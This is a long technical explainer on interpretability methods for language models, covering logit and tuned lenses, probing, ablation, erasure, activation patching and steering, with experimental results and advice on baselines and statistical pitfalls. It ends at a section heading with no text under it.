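"Bear" is one token whether it refers to an animal or means "endure", so identifying the token doesn't identify the sense. Scott and colleagues ran 167 pairs of sentences containing such words through GPT-2 Small. One pair was "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief". The average cosine distance between the two states of the ambiguous word rose from 0.07 in the early layers to 0.22 in the middle layers, then fell to 0.17 in the late layers. They found the same rise and partial fall in Llama-3.2-3B and the much larger Qwen2.5-32B.

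Over the same layers, the logit lens predictions for the next word moved further apart. In GPT-2 Small, the KL divergence between them rose from 2.1 to 10.7 to 16.5. Scott and colleagues conclude that late layers preserve the distinction between senses in a form that affects predictions more than it affects the angle between the states. This is possible because cosine distance depends mostly on the largest entries of a state, while the prediction can depend on small differences in directions that the unembedding weights heavily.

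However, some of the increase in KL divergence may come from their version of the lens. As they describe it, they multiplied the hidden state by the unembedding matrix without normalizing it first. Hidden states tend to grow with depth, and without normalization, larger states produce larger logits and more extreme probabilities. The divergence between two predictions can then grow even if the angle between the hidden states stays the same. An average divergence of 16.5 means that one context gives the other's preferred tokens less than a millionth of the probability the other gives them, which is more extreme than we would expect from GPT-2's real predictions.

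They also swapped the hidden states between the two sentences and checked how many of the model's top ten predictions then matched those of the sentence that supplied the state. For GPT-2 Small, the overlap was about 34% in the early layers, 78% in the middle layers and 97% in the late layers. The late-layer figure is weak evidence about word sense, because the final state at a position determines the prediction there. The middle-layer figure is more informative, since it shows that most of the context that matters for the prediction had already reached the word by then.

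This context includes much more than the sense of the word. "Bear" is a noun in one of the sentences above and a verb in the other, and the two sentences are about unrelated topics. In Llama's middle layers, the median distance was 0.55 between senses and 0.22 between reordered sentences, so word order alone doesn't explain the distances between senses. But reordered sentences share all their words, so this comparison can't separate the effect of a word's sense from the effect of the words around it. A better comparison would use the same sense of a word in two unrelated sentences.

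One of the published examples also can't work as intended. "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing" are identical through the word "bank", and these models compute each hidden state only from the current and earlier words, so the state at "bank" is the same in both. The experiments show that hidden states reflect context that often separates the senses of a word, but they don't yet isolate a feature for the sense itself.

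### The process behind the text

A good predictor may need to track something about the source of a text that its next prediction doesn't show. Suppose someone picks one of three coins, which land on heads 80%, 50% and 20% of the time, then tosses it repeatedly and writes down the results. A reader can't see which coin was picked but can hold a belief, meaning a probability for each coin, and update it after every toss.

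Compare a reader who is certain that the coin is fair with one who considers the 80% and 20% coins equally likely. Both give heads a probability of 50% on the next toss. If it does land on heads, the first reader still predicts 50%, while the second now gives the 80% coin a probability of 0.8 and predicts heads with a probability of

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

A language model would make the same next-token predictions whichever of these two beliefs its hidden states held, so a lens that captured only those predictions couldn't distinguish them. A probe trained to predict the belief could distinguish them if the hidden states contained that information.

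The coin example shows why a lens could miss beliefs in a language model's hidden states, but not that the states hold such beliefs. Theory doesn't guarantee that they do, because a transformer can attend to all the earlier tosses again at each position and recompute what it needs, without storing a complete belief in any one state. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* argues that language models do form such beliefs from the text in their prompt.

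In ordinary text, the language and the topic are hidden properties of this kind, since they are rarely stated but affect what follows. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must have had information about the language that didn't depend on the direction for the word "Spanish".

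Sun and colleagues found latents in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B that seem to track the current topic, although their meaning changes from text to text. They come in pairs with opposite directions. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers pushed the model's state in each direction and used another language model to judge which topic the resulting text resembled. For the 11 most successful pairs, the answer was unclear in 2–5% of cases when the judge compared the result with examples from the same text, but in 53–80% when the examples came from other texts.

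If this interpretation is correct, no fixed word could label such a direction, because it works more like a marker the model assigns to whatever topics a text contains. But Sun and colleagues can't rule out that each pair represents one general property too abstract for people to recognize.

### How much of the state do the words cover?

The most direct estimate comes from a study of Claude. Gurnee and colleagues approximated hidden states as sums of a few Jacobian lens vectors, each of which belongs to one token. They used about 25 vectors per state because adding more improved the approximation no more than adding random vectors did. These sums explained at most 10% of the states' variance at any layer they tested, after subtracting what an equal number of random vectors would explain.

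They obtained a similar figure for individual concepts. To get a vector for a concept, they asked the model about it, recorded the state just before the answer, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. A sum of 16 lens vectors explained a median of only 6–7% of the variance of such a vector. They also found that most features from sparse autoencoders don't align with the lens vectors, and that those that don't are mainly about syntax and similar bookkeeping.

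The 90% of Claude's states that 25 lens vectors don't capture could still include information about words. That figure depends on the limit of 25, because there are more tokens than dimensions and without a limit the lens vectors could probably reproduce any state completely. The lens also has no vectors for concepts that take several tokens to write. A word could be present in a direction that the lens doesn't associate with it, like the input words that probes recover from GPT-2 Small.

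Variance also doesn't measure information. A state could have one coordinate that is 10 or −10, depending on whether the text is in English, and ten coordinates that are each 1 or −1 and together identify one of 1,024 words. If all these values are equally likely and independent, the first coordinate has a variance of 100 and the other ten have a combined variance of 10. The language then accounts for 91% of the variance but only one of the eleven bits of information, and the word accounts for the other ten. Something similar happens in the middle layers of GPT-2 Small, where one direction accounts for over 90% of the variance but a probe can still identify most words.

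Variance does not measure importance either. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of an item from a category and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced part of the concept vector for its choice with the same part of another item's vector. They swapped either the part covered by lens vectors or the remainder, scaling both to the same size. Swapping the lens part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder, even though the remainder originally made up about 93% of the variance.

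This task favours the lens vectors because they are designed to capture the naming of a concept. Exchanging them made little or no difference to continuing a Spanish passage or breaking lines at the right width. How much a list of words misses therefore depends on what we want to know about the model.

### What survives in the scores

Fedzechkina and colleagues measured the loss of information more directly in three models with 7 to 11 billion parameters that accept images as well as text. They showed each model a picture of simple objects and asked it a question to answer in one word, such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They then trained probes to predict properties of the picture from lens readings as well as from hidden states.

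They compared the hidden state at its best layer with the scores that a tuned lens gives "yes" and "no" across all the layers. They also tested the model's final logits. These are the results of the linear probes for Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Input to the probe | Colour of the object asked about | Size of that object | Average error in the number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, best layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
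| Tuned lens, all spellings of "yes" and "no" | 84% | 87% | 0.74 |
| Tuned lens, two tokens | 62% | 81% | 1.13 |
| Final logits, two tokens | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| Final logits, as many as in the two-token lens reading | 85% | 81% | 1.27 |
| Baseline | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |

The lens readings for "yes" and "no" contain a lot of information about the picture, even though neither word names a colour or a size. The probe recovers this information from small variations in the scores from layer to layer. When the readings include other spellings, such as "Yes" and "NO", the probe recovers nearly as much about the object in the question as it does from the hidden state, though less about the other objects. The comparison slightly favours the lens, because its readings combine all the layers while the hidden state comes from only one.

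Some questions mention the colour, so a probe for colour might be recovering a word from the prompt instead of a property of the picture. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore looked separately at properties that the question didn't mention. Probes on the final logits predicted these somewhat less accurately than the properties it did mention, but still well above chance.

The last set of final logits, which is the same size as the two-token lens reading, does about as well as that reading, and better on colour. It has twice as many tokens as the model has layers, which is 66 to 82 depending on the model. Even when the researchers gave the probes only the 20 highest logits for each answer, the best probe still identified the colour 36–56% of the time, depending on the model. So the scores of a modest number of tokens can reveal properties that none of those tokens name.

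## Does the model use what a lens or probe reads?

Probes recovered an object's colour from small variations in the scores of "yes" and "no", but this doesn't show that the model uses those variations. Training fits a probe to whatever differences in the hidden states correlate with the labels. The logit lens needs no training, but it applies an output step that the model applies only to the final state. Neither method changes the computation, so neither can show what the model would do without the information. *PatchLens* calls such methods observational and contrasts them with interventional ones, which alter a state and measure how the output changes.

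The result of an intervention also depends on the layer where we make it. In the toy model with "cat", "dog" and "the", suppose the later layers use the third coordinate of the state (0.5, 1, 3) to compute what they add to it. If we set that coordinate to zero before they run, they add nothing and the output changes from "cat" to "dog". If we set it to zero after they run, the output is still "cat", because no word's row uses the third coordinate. A probe could read the coordinate equally well before and after those layers run.

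### Removing a component

The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero or with its average. Neuron 2123 in the last MLP of GPT-2 Small shows how much what can be read from a model can differ from what the model uses. Balogh (2026) found in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* that this neuron fires at 94.7% of positions where none of a group of seven other neurons fire, and at 0.5% of positions where all seven do. The pattern was absent in an untrained GPT-2, and none of 1,000 random groups of neurons with similar firing rates showed a pattern nearly as strong. Balogh interprets the neuron as signaling whether a token takes a nearly linear or a strongly nonlinear path through the MLP.

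Zeroing the neuron changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, and forcing it on where it is normally silent had no measurable effect. Removing the whole MLP, however, raised perplexity by 43.3% where none of the seven neurons fire and by 10.1% where all of them do. So the neuron marks the positions where the MLP matters most, but contributes almost nothing to the MLP's effect there.

The meaning of the neuron's signal is less clear. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh writes that the neuron detects tokens where the model "doesn't yet know what's happening". But in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, perplexity was only 5.4 where none of the seven fire, compared with 39.5 where all seven do, so the model predicted the next token unusually well where neuron 2123 is most active. The two preprints may be describing different sets of positions, since neuron 2123 fires on 11.3% of tokens in one and 70.9% in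 the other, with the same cut-off of 0.1. The pattern also didn't appear in the same layer of GPT-2 Medium or Large, although it isn't the last layer in those models.

A small average effect can hide larger ones. Silencing neuron 2123 together with the four that usually fire with it raised perplexity by 0.2% overall. Perplexity rose by 2.4% where few of the seven neurons fire and fell by 0.4% where most of them do.

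Ablating neurons can even have the opposite effect from what the reading suggested. Balogh applied an attribution method that Dai and colleagues had used to find "knowledge neurons", which supposedly store facts, in BERT. For each of 20 factual prompts, he zeroed the 20 highest-scoring neurons in GPT-2 Small's last MLP. The probability of the right answer rose by 8 percentage points on average, so the neurons had mostly been lowering it.

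If an ablation changes the output, the component mattered on those inputs, but possibly for a reason other than the feature a researcher read from it. If the output doesn't change, the model may not use the component, or other components may supply the same information.

### Erasing a probed property

A property such as part of speech is usually spread over many neurons, so removing one neuron is a poor test of whether the model uses that property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) instead removed every direction that a linear probe could use to detect the property. They studied the base version of BERT, which is about the size of GPT-2 Small and predicts words from the text on both sides.

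They first trained a linear probe for the property. If $W$ has one row of weights per label, the erased state is

$$h' = h - W^{+}W h$$

where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$, and $W^{+}Wh$ is the part of the state that the probe responds to. The erased state satisfies $Wh' = 0$, so the probe's weights can no longer distinguish the labels. A new probe may still find the property in other directions, so they trained another one on the erased states and repeated the procedure. They stopped when a probe did at most one point better than always guessing the most common label.

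Finally, they passed the erased states from BERT's last layer to its output step and measured how often BERT predicted the right word. Before the erasure, it did so 94% of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
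| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Part of speech is the clearest case of a property the output step uses, because erasing it did far more damage than removing random directions. The evidence is weaker for grammatical relations, because erasing them removed 738 of 768 directions, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave the true labels back to the model and retrained its output step. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had removed other information too.

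Phrase boundaries show the opposite pattern. A probe finds them fairly well, but erasing them did not hurt BERT's predictions. However, BERT could see the words it was predicting in this experiment, so it mostly had to repeat them. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.9% without phrase starts and to 56.2% without phrase ends. Removing random directions instead lowered it only to 57.5% and 57.3%. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries a little when it has to work out a word from context.

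Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure. Six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general, but the result for phrase boundaries shows that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model uses a property.

The method removes only linearly recoverable information, so a nonlinear component could still use what remains. The experiment also doesn't test whether BERT had already used the phrase boundaries in earlier layers, because the erased states went straight to the output step.

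### The directions a lens relies on

Belrose and colleagues used a similar kind of erasure to test the tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's output and could rely on features that the model doesn't use. Their method, causal basis extraction, first finds the directions that matter most to the lens. To erase a direction $v$ of length 1, they replace the state's component along it with that component's average $m_v$ over a sample of text:

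$$r(h, v) = h + (m_v - v \cdot h)\,v$$

The influence of $v$ on a function $f$, which can be the lens or the rest of the model, is the average change in its output distribution:

$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h, v))\big)\big]$$

They search for the direction that most influences the lens, then for the most influential direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. They then erase each direction from the model's own hidden states, at all positions at once, and let the remaining layers run.

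At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects of directions on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model. But even the directions with the least effect on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. This may be because later positions can use a state through attention, whereas the lens reads each position separately.

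The sizes of two effects can match even if the lens moves towards "dog" and the model towards "cat". Belrose and colleagues therefore also compared the directions of the changes. Let $a_v$ be the change in the log probability of token $v$ in the lens's output, and $b_v$ the change in the model's output. After subtracting the weighted average from each set of changes, their measure is a weighted correlation:

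$$\frac{\sum_v p_v\, a_v b_v}{\sqrt{\sum_v p_v\, a_v^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_v p_v\, b_v^2}}$$

Weighting by the model's original probabilities $p_v$ keeps thousands of rare tokens from dominating the result. The test replaces the part of a state that lies in the lens's ten most influential directions with the same part from another text's state. This keeps the altered state closer to what the model normally encounters than substituting an average would. In Pythia 160M, the lens and the model responded more similarly in later layers. At every layer, the responses were somewhat more similar with the tuned lens than with the logit lens.

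These results are good evidence that the tuned lens relies on features the model uses, but the lens may still compute a word before the model does. In the toy model, a tuned lens can compute "cat" from the third coordinate before the later layers do. Erasing that coordinate changes both the lens's reading and the model's output, so the lens passes the test even though it reads "cat" too early.

### Patching in a state from another input

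Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from a different input. *PatchLens* gives an example with "The Colosseum is in the city of", which a model completes with "Rome". The experimenter runs a source prompt about the Eiffel Tower and saves its hidden states. At layer 20, the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third at "Tower". The experimenter then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the layer 20 state at the matching position with the one saved from "Tower", and the model now predicts "Paris".

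Patching the state at "Tower" was enough to change the answer in this prompt. This doesn't show that the model used "France" or "Paris" from the reading, because the patch also replaced everything else in the state. Later layers might have recognized the Eiffel Tower and only then looked up the city.

A patch that changes nothing is also ambiguous. By a late layer, attention may already have copied the city to the last position. Patching the state at "Tower" would then have no effect, even if that state still contained "Paris". Researchers therefore usually repeat the patch at many layers and positions, with many pairs of prompts.

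Researchers can also intervene on the route between positions. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 Small 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model preferred the false answer from the prompt, here "Google", in 96% of cases. In logit lens readings at the last position, the scores of both answers rose through the layers, and the false one pulled ahead after the fifth. Separate readings of the attention heads suggested that the true answer gained mainly from heads that lowered the false one's score. Ortu and colleagues used the readings to decide where to intervene, then multiplied a few individual attention weights. This substantially strengthened the true answer, showing that these weights affect the model's answer, which the readings alone could not show.

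### Output that later layers erase

Patching can also show that an attribution is misleading. Direct logit attribution, which applies the unembedding to one component's output, counts everything the component adds to a token's score, even if later layers remove it. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of this in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with hidden states of 512 numbers.

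They measured how much of a component's output $b$ is still present in a later state $a$ with the projection ratio

$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|^2}$$

which is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if none of it remains. For one attention head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer. It fell to 0.12 after the attention part of the third. Six of that layer's eight heads were writing in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed about 91% of the first head's output.

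To test whether the six later heads were responding to the earlier head, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the information the six heads copy, leaving everything else unchanged. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on the later heads reading the earlier head's output. This supports Elhage and colleagues' suggestion that some components clear space in the residual stream, although the experiments don't show what the output was used for before it was erased.

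The attributions of the first head and the six later erasing heads largely cancelled, with a correlation of −0.70. On average, the erasing heads offset about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution to the top token's margin over the runner-up.

Janiak and colleagues then constructed four prompts on which the attribution misleads. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Direct logit attribution shows the first-layer head favouring "bottom" over "top", which suggests that it used the context. But its attributed contribution hardly changed when they fed it states from 300 unrelated texts, so the head favours "bottom" regardless of the context. As expected, the contributions of the other heads with high attributions on these prompts changed sharply when their inputs did.

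The arithmetic of the attribution is correct, because the sum includes the later heads' negative terms, but it is a mistake to interpret one term alone. A logit lens reading between the first and third layers would have a related problem, since it would include the push towards "bottom" that the later heads remove. Janiak and colleagues studied only one model and one head in detail, so it isn't known how common such erasure is.

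### Adding a direction

A researcher can also steer a model by adding a direction to a state. Li and Subramani did this with the inflections that their probes had read accurately. To turn past tense into the "-ing" form, they subtracted the average state of "-ed" words from the average state of "-ing" words. They multiplied this difference, $v$, by a strength $\lambda$ and added the result to the state of a word such as "jumped". In most models, a strength of 5 was enough to change the inflection in a large share of cases.

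However, the judge of success was their own linear classifier, and the model's output played no part. A linear classifier must respond to such a vector. Let $d$ be its weights for "-ing" minus its weights for "-ed", so that it prefers "-ing" when $h \cdot d$ is positive. After steering, this becomes

$$(h + \lambda v)\cdot d = h \cdot d + \lambda\, v \cdot d$$

Because $v$ is the difference between the two averages, $v \cdot d$ is the gap between the average scores of "-ing" words and "-ed" words. This gap is positive for any classifier that separates the two groups on average. Adding $v$ at a strength of 1 moves the average "-ed" word to the average score of "-ing" words, and a strength of 5 moves it five times as far. The classifier would therefore change its answer even if no later layer used that direction.

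This assumes that Li and Subramani didn't rescale the vector. If they gave it a fixed length, it could be too small to matter in layers where the hidden states have very large entries. That might explain why steering worked less well in the middle layers of some models, even though probe accuracy stayed high there. In either case, the experiment describes the geometry of the states and the classifier. Li and Subramani acknowledge that they measured changes in the classifier's output, not in what the model goes on to write.

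A better test would steer "jumped" and check whether the model continues the sentence as if it had read "jumping". It would also need a control with random vectors of the same length, because any large enough addition will change the output. A successful result would show that the model can respond to the direction, but not that it relies on that direction in ordinary text.

### Swapping one word for another

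*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* combines removal and addition in one intervention. The Jacobian lens assigns each token a direction in the hidden states of each layer. To replace "Soccer" with "Rugby", Gurnee and colleagues put the two directions into a matrix $V$ as columns and compute the state's coordinates along them, $c = V^{+}h$. They then exchange the two coordinates:

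$$h' = h + V(\mathrm{swap}(c) - c)$$

If the coordinates were 4 for "Soccer" and 1 for "Rugby", they become 1 and 4. The rest of the state doesn't change.

They used this swap in the experiment described earlier, in which Claude thought of an item from a category and then named it. The new items hadn't been among its top ten outputs, and a swap succeeded if the new item reached the top five. For comparison, they swapped either the part of a concept vector that lens vectors cover or the remainder. In a second experiment, they swapped the unspoken step in two-step questions. For example, when the question was how many legs the animal that spins webs has, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Here a swap succeeded only if the new answer ranked first.

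| What was swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| The two words' lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Lens part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with lens coordinates clamped | no effect | 6% |

The last row controls for the possibility that swapping the remainder leads later layers to compute the new concept and write it into the lens directions. The researchers clamped the relevant lens coordinates to their values from the original run. Swapping the remainder then no longer affected naming, so they conclude that its small effect had depended on the lens directions.

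For naming, this control is weaker than it looks, because near the output a word's lens direction is almost the same as its row in the unembedding. If the clamp extended to the last layers, it would have kept the new item's score from rising by any route. This problem affects the two-step questions less because the clamped coordinates belong to the unspoken step, not the answer, so the fall from 28% to 6% is better evidence.

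The naming task also favours the lens because it measures only what the model reports, so the 88% mainly confirms that the lens works as designed. The two-step questions are a stronger test of whether the model uses what the lens reads, because the swapped word is not the answer. A lens vector for "spider" might still contain a little of "8", but swapping the unspoken step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model used the step to compute the answer.

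All of these experiments used Claude models. The effects were less selective in the open models that *JLence* tested, so the percentages may not hold for small models.

Even in Claude, a word can appear in a reading without affecting the task at hand. Swapping the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" changed which author Claude named, but not the language in which it continued the passage. Such swaps also had little effect when Claude had to detect a sentence in a different language. Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the readings about equally often whether or not the swap affected the task. However, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the directions only at the question's tokens, so the model could still have got the original language from the passage.

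## How can the check be run on a small model?

Suppose we run GPT-2 Small on "She left the keys on the table" and want to know what the hidden state at " keys" encodes after six of the model's twelve layers. The state might identify the current word (" keys"), predict the next word (" on"), or encode only that the current word is a plural noun.

The first two claims can both be true. "Only" is harder to establish because it requires evidence that the state doesn't identify the word, and one decoder's failure to recover the word is weak evidence of that.

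We should choose the state, the words and the measure of success before looking at any results. "Layer 6" is ambiguous because Balogh calls the state after six layers layer 5. Anyone who looked up his layer 6 would expect the tuned lens to be right 19.0% of the time instead of 16.2%. We can avoid this by labelling the embedding "state 0", so that the state we want, the one after six layers, is state 6.

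Li and Subramani trained linear probes that identified 67% of lexemes and 97% of inflections at half depth, which should be state 6. It therefore already looks doubtful that the state encodes only the grammatical form. But their control was random labels, which leaves several other explanations open.

### Taking the readings

We run a few hundred Wikipedia passages through the model and save state 6 at each noun. We apply the logit lens and a tuned lens to these states and record how often each lens's top token matches the next word in the text and how often it matches the model's final prediction. We also train a linear probe on the states to tell singular nouns from plural ones.

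To decode the current word, we should fit the same ridge regression with the token's embedding vector as the target, then pick whichever of the embedding matrix's 50,257 rows is nearest to the prediction. This works better than a probe with one class per word, which can predict only words in its training data. Because the regression learns a map from states to embeddings, we can test it on words that were not in its training data.

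The code is short, but most mistakes in it don't cause an error message. A common one is leaving out the final normalization, which mlxterp's *Tutorial 1*, a beginner's guide from an interpretability software library, calls critical. Comparing the lens's output after the last layer with the model's output reveals this mistake. However, some libraries return the last state already normalized, and normalizing it again makes a correct lens fail the comparison.

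It's also easy to save the wrong vector. Li and Subramani trained lexeme probes on both attention outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layers, the probes were roughly 20–40% accurate on the attention outputs and 60–90% accurate on the residual stream.

In running text, the correct token after " keys" is " on", with a leading space, not "on". An exercise in the mlxterp tutorial handles this by looking for the expected word anywhere in the top token, ignoring case. That accepts both "Paris" and " Paris", but a search for "to" would also accept "Tokyo". It's safer to list the acceptable token IDs in advance.

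The lens can't rank words of several tokens, so they need a separate test. Li and Subramani also tried analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to what?" on the embeddings of several models. The analogies worked markedly better with whole-word tokens than with the averaged or summed pieces of a word. The main test should therefore use only single-token words, which tend to be more common, and its conclusion applies only to them.

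We should also leave out the first position of each text. The token there has no context and usually no leading space, and attention heads often put much of their weight on it, whichever token it is. In GPT-2, the state at this position also has some very large entries in the middle layers. Li and Subramani gave the models one sentence at a time, so every opening word was in this position. That may partly explain why a single direction accounted for over 90% of the variation between GPT-2 Small's middle-layer states.

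### What does each baseline rule out?

Testing the embedding alone shows what we can read before any layer has run. For inflection, Li and Subramani's probe was only about three points more accurate at half depth than at the start of GPT-2 Small, though this gain removed half of the remaining errors. For the next word, the tuned lens was more than four times as accurate at state 6 as at the embedding, so most of its accuracy depends on the layers. For the current word, the embedding identifies a single-token word by construction, so testing later states measures how much of that information remains.

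A randomly initialized network shows what the architecture preserves without training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study that found apparent brain responses in a dead salmon shown photographs of people. The paper reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights. On 300 film reviews, some components of its hidden states correlated with whether the review was positive, at the 5% significance level without correction for multiple tests. A simple probe also did better than chance. This is possible because even random weights turn different words into different vectors, and positive and negative reviews use different words.

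We could probably identify the current word very well from state 6 of a GPT-2 with random weights. The trained model's state would still encode the word, but that would not be evidence of what the model learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends choosing a baseline that fits the question. We can keep GPT-2's trained embeddings and randomize only the first six layers to test whether the training of those layers matters. We can instead apply a random rotation to the states, as in nostalgebraist's thought experiment, to test whether a reading depends on how the states line up with the vocabulary.

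To test the procedure, we can randomly reassign the labels "singular" and "plural" among the training examples. A probe trained on these shuffled labels should do no better on the test set than always guessing the more common form. If it does better, the test labels have probably leaked into training. Repeating the shuffle many times also shows how much the score varies by chance. Shuffling can give the same word different labels in different occurrences, unlike the random labels used to compute selectivity, which are fixed for each word.

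Holding out words tests whether the probe learned grammar or memorized which nouns are plural. Both forms of a noun have to be in the same set, so if " keys" is in the test set, " key" must be there too. In a random network, the vectors for " keys" and " tables" have nothing in common, so a probe tested on new nouns would have to rely on hints from earlier words, such as "two". If the trained model does much better, training must have given plural nouns something in common.

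That common feature might still be spelling, because most English plurals end in "s". We can check this with irregular plurals such as " children" and singular nouns such as " bus". Nouns with the same singular and plural form, such as " aircraft", are an even better test. The token is the same in "this aircraft" and "these aircraft", so the probe can't tell them apart at the embedding. If it can at state 6, the information came from the context. Li and Subramani note that words with one form for several functions would help separate form from function, but they didn't examine such cases.

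Overall token frequency matters most for the lens. At state 6, the logit lens is only about twice as accurate as always guessing "the". The singular–plural probe needs a similar comparison with always answering "singular".

To put error bars on any of these scores, we should resample whole texts, as Balogh did, because neighbouring tokens aren't independent.

### "Dog" where there is no dog

A lens can also favour one word everywhere. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) found a clear example in GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters. They trained a small adapter that turns each patch of an image into a vector the model can process like a token. At every layer, they compared the lens scores of two words at each patch, each word with a leading space.

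On six images of cats with no dogs, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" on the patches showing the cats until about layer 45 of 78. Someone who had tested only pictures of dogs would have concluded that the early layers recognized dogs.

Lee and colleagues subtracted how often "dog" won on cat patches from how often it won on dog patches. With the logit lens, this difference was weak and unstable before about layer 50, and it fell to zero around layer 25 and again at layers 41–43. The Jacobian lens distinguished the two animals from the first layer onward, so the information was there. In Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, however, the Jacobian lens did poorly and the logit lens worked better in the late layers, so the better lens for one model may not be the better one for another.

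The paper's logit lens formula also leaves out the final normalization. Dividing two words' scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is higher, but the normalization also multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned scale, which can change the order. This omission may explain some of the early preference for "dog".

For GPT-2 Small, we can correct for such preferences by comparing a word's lens probability at one position with its average over many positions at the same layer:

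$$s_l(v) = \log \tilde p_l(v) - \log \bar q_l(v)$$

A word that the lens gives the same probability everywhere scores zero. The score works well for comparing a few words chosen in advance, but less well for ranking the whole vocabulary, because a very rare token can get a high score from a tiny probability.

### A silent middle layer

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) show why each layer needs its own baseline. They trained variants of the 16-layer OLMo2-1B to have one of three harmless habits: repeating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. They ran each variant and the original model on 10,000 chat exchanges, subtracted one model's hidden states from the other's, and applied the logit lens to the differences. They then used another language model to label which of the top 100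 tokens related to the habit, and added up the probabilities of those tokens.

To estimate how high this score could be by chance, they also had the judge for each habit score variants with a different habit, and used the results to set a noise floor. At layer 7, counting from zero, almost every variant scored at or below it. Only the submarine variants scored above it, and their scores were much higher at layers 14 and 15, the last two. In one submarine variant, submarine-related tokens had 0.04% of the probability at layer 7, 0.3% at layer 14 and 69% at layer 15.

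Raw scores can mislead. One Italian-food variant scored 2.4% at layer 7 and only 0.3% at layer 14, yet Szablewski and colleagues considered the layer 7 score to be within the noise. If that's right, the judge must sometimes have found "Italian" tokens in the cake and submarine variants too.

The logit lens showed noise at layer 7, but other methods found traces of the habits there. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's hidden states in words, worked well at both layer 7 and layer 14. Adding the layer 7 difference to the model's states also revealed the preference for Italian food more clearly than doing the same at the later layers, so the information that the logit lens missed could affect what the model wrote.

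The comparison with the original model was also essential, because applying the lens to the submarine variants' own states at layer 15 gave submarine-related tokens at most about 0.001% of the probability.

### Long lists and many layers

A striking token in a long list is weak evidence. Suppose 100 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens seem related to keys and locks. A random list of 50 tokens then has about a 10% chance of containing at least one of them. With one such list for each of twelve layers, the chance that at least one list contains a related token rises to about 70% if the lists are independent.

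The length of the list matters less if we count tokens systematically. *Diff Mining* (2026) tries to identify what a model was fine-tuned for by counting how often each token appears among those whose logits rise most, across many texts and positions. It tested lists of 5 to 5,000 tokens and got good results with any length from 100 up. Tokens that appear by accident average out over many contexts, whereas picking tokens by eye selects for them.

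Choosing the layer after seeing the results causes a similar problem. If we test all 13 states at the 5% level and none of them encodes the word, the chance of at least one false positive is up to 49% if the tests are independent. Szablewski and colleagues report the best layer for each method and acknowledge that their intervals for activation oracles don't account for this selection.

We can avoid the problem by committing to state 6, or by choosing the layer on one set of texts and measuring it on another. Lee and colleagues used the second approach when they tested a related model on damaged images. They tried eight kinds of damage on 180 questions, chose the two worst, and measured them again on 1,550 other questions. Accuracy fell by 21 and 17 points, about as much as in the first round, so the original effects weren't caused by the selection.

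Cut-offs need the same care because they affect the measured firing rate. The rates given earlier for neuron 2123 in GPT-2 Small were 70.9% with a cut-off of 0.1 and 11.3% with a cut-off of 1.0. Balogh set the higher cut-off between two clusters of activations, where few values fall, and reports similar results for cut-offs from 0.7 to 1.5.

### Testing whether the model uses the plural

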